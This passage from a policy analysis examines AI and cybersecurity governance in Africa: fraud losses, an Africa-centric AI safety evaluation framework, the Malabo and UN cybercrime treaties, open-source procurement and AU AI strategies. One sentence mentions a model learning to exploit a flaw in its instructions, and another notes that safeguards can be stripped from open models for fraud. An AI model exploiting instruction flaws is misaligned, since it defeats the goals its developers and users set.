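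Such losses can be severe for the victims. *GuardSec* (2026), a paper proposing a fraud-detection website for African users, puts the loss per victim at $425 in Nigeria and $800 in South Africa. It compares these losses with monthly incomes of $200 to $400 across much of Sub-Saharan Africa, so a single fraud would cost one to four months' income. The comparison is rough, since the victims may earn more than the typical person, and the losses come from online fraud in general. Businesses also lose money. In August 2025 ransomware stopped cargo clearance at Nigeria's major ports, much as it had at Transnet, and led to an estimated $18 million in storage fees, most of which importers and their customers presumably paid.

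These losses fit the claim that people with little control over a system suffer when it fails, but they don't show that foreign suppliers passed the cost on to them. INTERPOL attributes much of the mobile-money fraud to weak identity checks by phone companies, which African regulators can address. Tanzania reported a 19 per cent fall in attempted fraud after it enforced its SIM registration rules more strictly.

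### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, February 2026) argues that most safety tests of advanced AI take place in Western conditions and may miss dangers that arise elsewhere. It divides risk into hazard (the source of danger), vulnerability (a weakness that lets the hazard do harm) and exposure (how much people and systems come into contact with the hazard).

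They use malaria as an example. The World Health Organization's eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s took much the same approach everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but health systems were weaker and large areas were affected. In the invented case of the mobile-money filter, the hazard is a wrong decision by the AI. Having nobody to hear an appeal is a vulnerability, and exposure grows with the number of people who keep their money on their phones.

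This framework supports part of the 2022 argument because it explains how the same AI system could do more harm in one country than in another. Ireri and colleagues point out that only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. A clinic that depends on AI for advice needs another way to work when the power fails. But assessing hazard, vulnerability and exposure does not establish who created a risk or who ought to pay for it, the questions that most interested Calandro and Rens.

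The two papers also address different kinds of harm. Ireri and colleagues are concerned with sudden disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5 per cent of its annual economic output, and that would not have happened without advanced AI. The Transnet attack does not meet the last condition, since it involved no known use of AI. It was also far too small, as 5 per cent of South Africa's output in 2021 was about ZAR350 billion, seven times the estimate for a whole year of lost mineral exports. Most of the fraud in INTERPOL's report would not qualify either, although it is central to what Calandro and Rens call AI security risk.

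Ireri and colleagues find no way of pursuing the wrong goal that is unique to AI systems in Africa. Developers everywhere train models by similar methods, so a model that learns to exploit a flaw in its instructions can do so anywhere. African conditions may expose such faults, for example when people use a language that was rare in the training data, and may make the consequences worse. On this account, better testing in Africa would also benefit people elsewhere. This is more hopeful than an account in which suppliers gain from leaving the risk with their customers.

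Ireri and colleagues' discussion of thresholds comes closest to the claim that foreign companies set the terms of security. Anthropic and OpenAI set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6 per cent of the United Kingdom's annual output but roughly 150 per cent of Kenya's. An AI disaster could therefore wipe out a year of Kenya's output and still fall below the companies' financial threshold, although it might qualify on the number of deaths. For this reason, Ireri and colleagues define their threshold as a percentage of national output.

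Their paper proposes tests but does not measure how often systems that passed in one country later failed in another. Researchers may soon be able to make that comparison. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Researchers could record how often the tools give wrong advice, whether staff notice, and who has the power to correct the fault.

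## Recommendations to African governments and the African Union

Calandro and his colleagues have advised African governments on cybersecurity since 2019, and Research ICT Africa has advised them on AI since 2022. Calandro's name does not appear on any of the AI advice in the table.

| Date | Author | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Calandro and Berglund | Coordinate donors better, and put existing UN norms into practice before negotiating new binding treaties |
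| March 2022 | Research ICT Africa (unsigned post) | Base AI policy on human rights, and buy only open-source AI |
| 2022 | C3SA | Adopt national cybersecurity strategies, create a SADC programme and ratify treaties |
| October 2023 | Research ICT Africa (submission to the UN) | Recognise that AI security risk falls hardest on those least able to deal with it |
| July 2025 | Timcke | Govern AI security across the continent, with a revised Malabo Convention and protection for rights |

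### Norms and treaties

The norms Calandro and Berglund had in mind are voluntary, and a group of government experts at the UN agreed a list of them in 2015. For example, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or attack each other's incident response teams, and they should help when another state asks. A government can follow most of these norms without a new law, but it needs an office that can answer a request for help. In 2019 a foreign government would have struggled to find such an office in seven SADC states.

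In its 2022 report, C3SA, a centre that Calandro co-directed, urged governments to ratify treaties. This is compatible with Calandro and Berglund's scepticism of new treaties, because a government can only ratify one that already exists. The main candidates in 2022 were the Malabo Convention and the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty of 2001, and both are older than the 2019 study. The conventions require a state to make certain acts crimes, which helps its police work with police elsewhere, while the UN norms mainly concern how governments treat one another.

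A small ministry may still have to choose between the two pieces of advice, because the lawyers who would draft a cybercrime bill may be the same people who would set up a contact point for other governments. The 2019 advice favours the contact point, which is sensible where a law takes years to pass, but less so where the police need such a law to obtain evidence lawfully.

When C3SA announced its study of the region, Calandro said comprehensive cybersecurity strategies should become a priority for every SADC country. He added that strategies would not be enough and that governments would have to work hard to carry them out. His advice on the UN norms also emphasized keeping existing commitments.

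The regional programme that C3SA recommended might also reduce the problem of competing donors, since donors who pay into one programme are less likely to fund laws that contradict each other. SADC would need staff to run it, and member states would have to agree on what they wanted from it.

### Which treaties governments have joined

As of 8 July 2024, only 16 of the African Union's 55 member states had ratified the Malabo Convention (African Union, 2024). Another 13 had signed but not ratified it, including Benin, which signed in January 2015. Among SADC states, Angola, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia and Zambia had ratified it, Comoros, Lesotho and South Africa had only signed, and the other eight had done neither. São Tomé and Príncipe was the only state to ratify the treaty in the year after it entered into force in June 2023.

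The number may have risen since. Youth Democracy Cohort puts it at 20 for 2026, which would still leave 35 states outside the treaty, but that figure needs checking against an official list. Kenya is one of the slower states. Its Cabinet approved the treaty in 2025, but the National Assembly had yet to vote on it, according to Citizen Digital's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*.

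A country may still need new laws after ratification. Angola ratified in 2020, but its parliament approved a new cybersecurity law only in August 2026, by 104 votes to 56. allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) reports that the law covers preventing, detecting and recovering from incidents, and sets fines as multiples of the minimum wage. Angola may have met some of its treaty obligations through earlier laws, but it evidently still saw a gap.

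Some SADC states have meanwhile turned to other treaties. In July 2026 the National Assembly of Seychelles voted unanimously to join the Budapest Convention, according to Seychelles Nation's *Assembly approves accession to Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*. That September, the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported in *Мадагаскар присоединился к Конвенции ООН против киберпреступности* (2026) that Madagascar had become the 82nd state to sign the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Neither country had signed the Malabo Convention by July 2024. They may have good reasons for turning elsewhere, because cybercriminals and the servers they use are often outside Africa, where an African Union treaty has no force.

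The UN convention is the kind of new binding treaty that Calandro and Berglund wanted to postpone. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, after negotiations that Algeria chaired, and it opened for signature in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) argues that the convention suits African priorities because it emphasises international cooperation, technical assistance and capacity building. That weakens the 2019 objection, since a treaty that brings help with training could make a state more ready. But donors will provide that help, and they will still have to coordinate it.

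In October 2026 Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argued in African Arguments that Africa has enough legal frameworks and that its institutions need to work together better. The main evidence in the article, *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (allAfrica, 2026), is Operation Serengeti 2.0, a police operation in 18 African countries and the United Kingdom between June and August 2025. Police made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million. The United Kingdom cannot join an African Union treaty, so the operation did not depend on every participant being a party to the Malabo Convention. However, the arrests may not all lead to convictions, and a court may reject evidence that police obtained without legal authority. Skweyiya-Gushu accepts that investigators still need lawful powers and safeguards.

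The article also proposes a regular continental exercise modelled on Locked Shields, which a NATO-affiliated centre runs every year. About 4,000 people from 41 countries took part in 2026. In the African version, police, response teams, banks and phone companies might practise dealing with ransomware on a regional electricity network. The exercise would quickly reveal any country where it was unclear who was in charge.

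### Adding AI to the Malabo Convention

In its 2023 submission to the UN advisory body on AI, Research ICT Africa argued that existing risk assessment methods miss much of the harm from AI, because computer system failures can also damage people's livelihoods and political life. It defined AI security risk as the possible harm from AI-powered attacks and data breaches. This is narrower than Calandro and Rens's definition, which includes AI that fails without an attacker. The organisation also complained that advocates overstated what some AI systems could do, but AI has improved so much since then that this complaint now needs new evidence.

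Timcke's 2025 brief is more specific about what the African Union should do. He calls for a coordinated continental approach that strengthens institutions, revises regional treaties to address AI-specific threats, and puts the protection of rights at the centre of cybersecurity policy. He counts excessive surveillance, attacks on infrastructure and AI-enabled misinformation among these threats. He also argues that weak cybersecurity holds back trade between African countries and investment in their digital economies. In May 2023, when one such treaty was about to enter into force, Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023) had already urged the Union to address the treaty's gaps, including human rights in the use of AI.

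Much AI-enabled crime may not need a new treaty, because fraud with a cloned voice is still fraud, and an attacker who corrupts an AI system's training data has often broken into a computer to do it. The legal gap is clearer where nobody has committed a crime. For example, the Malabo Convention restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but that rule may not cover an official who approves whatever the software recommends. Calandro and Rens's worry about excessive trust in AI applies to such an official.

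Revising the treaty would also be slow. The original took nine years to enter into force, and a new text would probably need its own round of ratifications. Governments that have not yet ratified might wait for it. A separate protocol on AI would avoid some of this, because willing states could adopt it while the existing treaty stayed in force. The Budapest Convention has grown this way. Morocco joined the main treaty in 2018 and signed an additional protocol on electronic evidence in 2022, according to allAfrica.

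### Human rights and vague definitions

Before Timcke insisted on rights, Research ICT Africa said in its unsigned post of March 2022 that AI policy should start from human rights. It warned that a policy built around security risks without clearly defining them could give authoritarian governments more control over people's rights.

A law that let the security services intercept messages to prevent "harmful uses of AI" would cover a fake video of a bank manager asking for a transfer, but it might also cover a satirical video of the president. The agency seeking to use the power would also decide when it applies. A judge reviewing a warrant request would have no standard to test it against, and people who never learn that they were under surveillance could not challenge it. A safer law would name the act, such as impersonating someone to obtain money, require a warrant with a time limit,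 and make the agency publish how often it used the power.

The UN cybercrime convention provides for states to share electronic evidence about any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each state sets its own sentences, so a government that punishes online insults to the president with five years in prison could ask other states for evidence against its critics. Those states may refuse, but someone has to examine the request and recognise that it targets critics.

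The Malabo Convention might restrain surveillance or assist it. Janet Ramatoulie Sallah-Njie, vice-chairperson of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, urged states to ratify it partly because it would help to curb unchecked surveillance, according to allAfrica's *Gambia*. It is most likely to do so where the data protection authority is truly independent. If the government controls the authority, the treaty's cybercrime chapter may help the police more than its personal data chapter protects citizens.

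### Open-source procurement

The same Research ICT Africa post recommends that African states "only procure open source" AI because, it argues, closed systems leave no room for scrutiny. It predicts fierce resistance from the dominant technology companies, which it says also resisted earlier attempts by African states to use open-source software.

Scrutiny is a strong argument for open software. A government or local university can check it for hidden weaknesses, and another company can repair it if the original supplier loses interest. In the invented example of the mobile-money filter, a regulator could test the filter on past payment records to see how many honest traders it would block. The company could also run it on servers inside the country.

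However, openness means less for AI than for ordinary software. A developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, but keep the training data secret. Anyone with suitable computers can then test and adapt the model, but nobody can read the weights the way a programmer reads code. A government that adopted the rule would have to decide what suppliers must publish, and the post gives no guidance on this.

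Cost is one objection. An open model may be free to download, but a ministry still has to pay for computers, electricity and people to run it. Support is also a problem. Transnet had outsourced even its email, and it would hardly have found an AI system easier to maintain. A ministry could hire a company to maintain the system, but it would then depend on that company instead of the original supplier.

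Openness can also help or harm security. Outsiders can find and report flaws, but attackers can study the same system, and a published fix does not protect a ministry that fails to install it. People can also remove the safeguards from an open model and use it for fraud, though they can do this whatever governments buy. Secrecy is a poor defence, but a large supplier may fix its closed product faster than a small ministry can fix an open one. A strict openness rule would also exclude a closed system that worked better, such as a filter that missed fewer frauds.

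The post describes planned research into how far closed source makes risks worse, so the recommendation came before the evidence. A more flexible rule would secure much of the benefit. Governments could insist on contracts that let them test a system on local data, see records of its errors and move their data to another supplier. They could require open source only for systems that help decide who gets welfare payments or whom the police investigate, where a hidden fault does the most harm.

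### The Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024, calls for regulatory standards for public procurement of AI. It also recommends public registers of the AI systems in use in member states, with details of who may be affected, what incidents have occurred and how to complain. Such a register could record failures that involve no attacker and never appear in crime statistics.

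The Union wants governments to review and upgrade their cybersecurity strategies to match the risks of AI. It also plans an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security, an annual conference, and a centre of excellence to study risks to digital systems, politics and critical infrastructure. It warns that an AI system used for military purposes might wrongly predict a conflict and prompt each side to respond to the other's preparations.

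Some of this resembles Research ICT Africa's advice. The 2022 post also warned that governments might overreact if they relied on AI to assess threats to national security. These concerns were common by 2024, so the resemblance is not evidence that the Union took them from Research ICT Africa. The strategy's acknowledgements list dozens of contributors, but not Calandro, Rens or Timcke.

The strategy cites a British government paper as the source of its list of threats from generative AI. It also gives EU, British and Canadian rules as examples for African governments to consider. The Canadian example was a bill that lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law, which shows why the 2022 post's warning about foreign policy tools matters. Borrowing a list of threats is less risky, provided that somebody checks whether it fits African conditions, since a British list is unlikely to give much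 weight to mobile-money fraud.

The African Union's timetable called for member states and the Union to create governance frameworks and national strategies in 2025 and 2026, when the Union would also designate its centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects begin in 2028. The Union's Commission is responsible for the conference and the expert group, but the security provisions specify neither a host for the centre nor a budget for any of the work. Those details might belong in the five-year implementation plan that the strategy requires the Commission to write. Under the CMM, the implementation of a strategy without named bodies and budgets would not count as established.

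### National AI strategies

Member states are ultimately responsible for carrying out the continental strategy, mainly through their own AI strategies. In July 2024 the African Union counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Of these, only Mauritius belongs to SADC. Kenya, South Africa and Uganda were dealing with AI alongside other new technologies. The count is now only a baseline, since Kenya, for one, published its own AI strategy in March 2025.

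Some African countries with AI strategies had not joined the Malabo Convention, the continent's treaty on data and cybersecurity, by July 2024. Of six countries with strategies, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal had ratified it, Benin had only signed it, and Algeria and Egypt had done neither. Six countries are too few to support a general conclusion about how closely AI strategies and treaty membership are related.

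The Union's summaries of these strategies mostly describe their aims, so readers cannot tell how many have a budget, a responsible body and a way of monitoring progress. That count would be a better measure of readiness than the total number of strategies. The Union expects governments to evaluate their own progress, including budgets, funding and specific targets, and it plans an index of how ready each country is for AI. If governments supply all the figures, the index will have the same weakness as the Global Cybersecurity Index.

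Rwanda's 2023 policy shows what such an index would need to check. According to the African Union, Rwanda wants to become "Africa's AI lab", train more people and use AI to transform public services. The closest thing to a cybersecurity duty in the Union's account is the aim of an "open and secure data ecosystem". The Union also names the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, but the Centre's job is to support the government's use of AI, so it is badly placed to investigate AI failures.

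The policy may contain duties that a one-paragraph summary omits. Rwanda also has a suitable institution, the National Cyber Security Authority, which supervises data protection too. An assessor would need to find out whether the authority is explicitly responsible for handling attacks on AI systems and has the money and staff to do so. The assessor should also ask who would investigate if a public service's AI system made serious mistakes without an attacker being involved.
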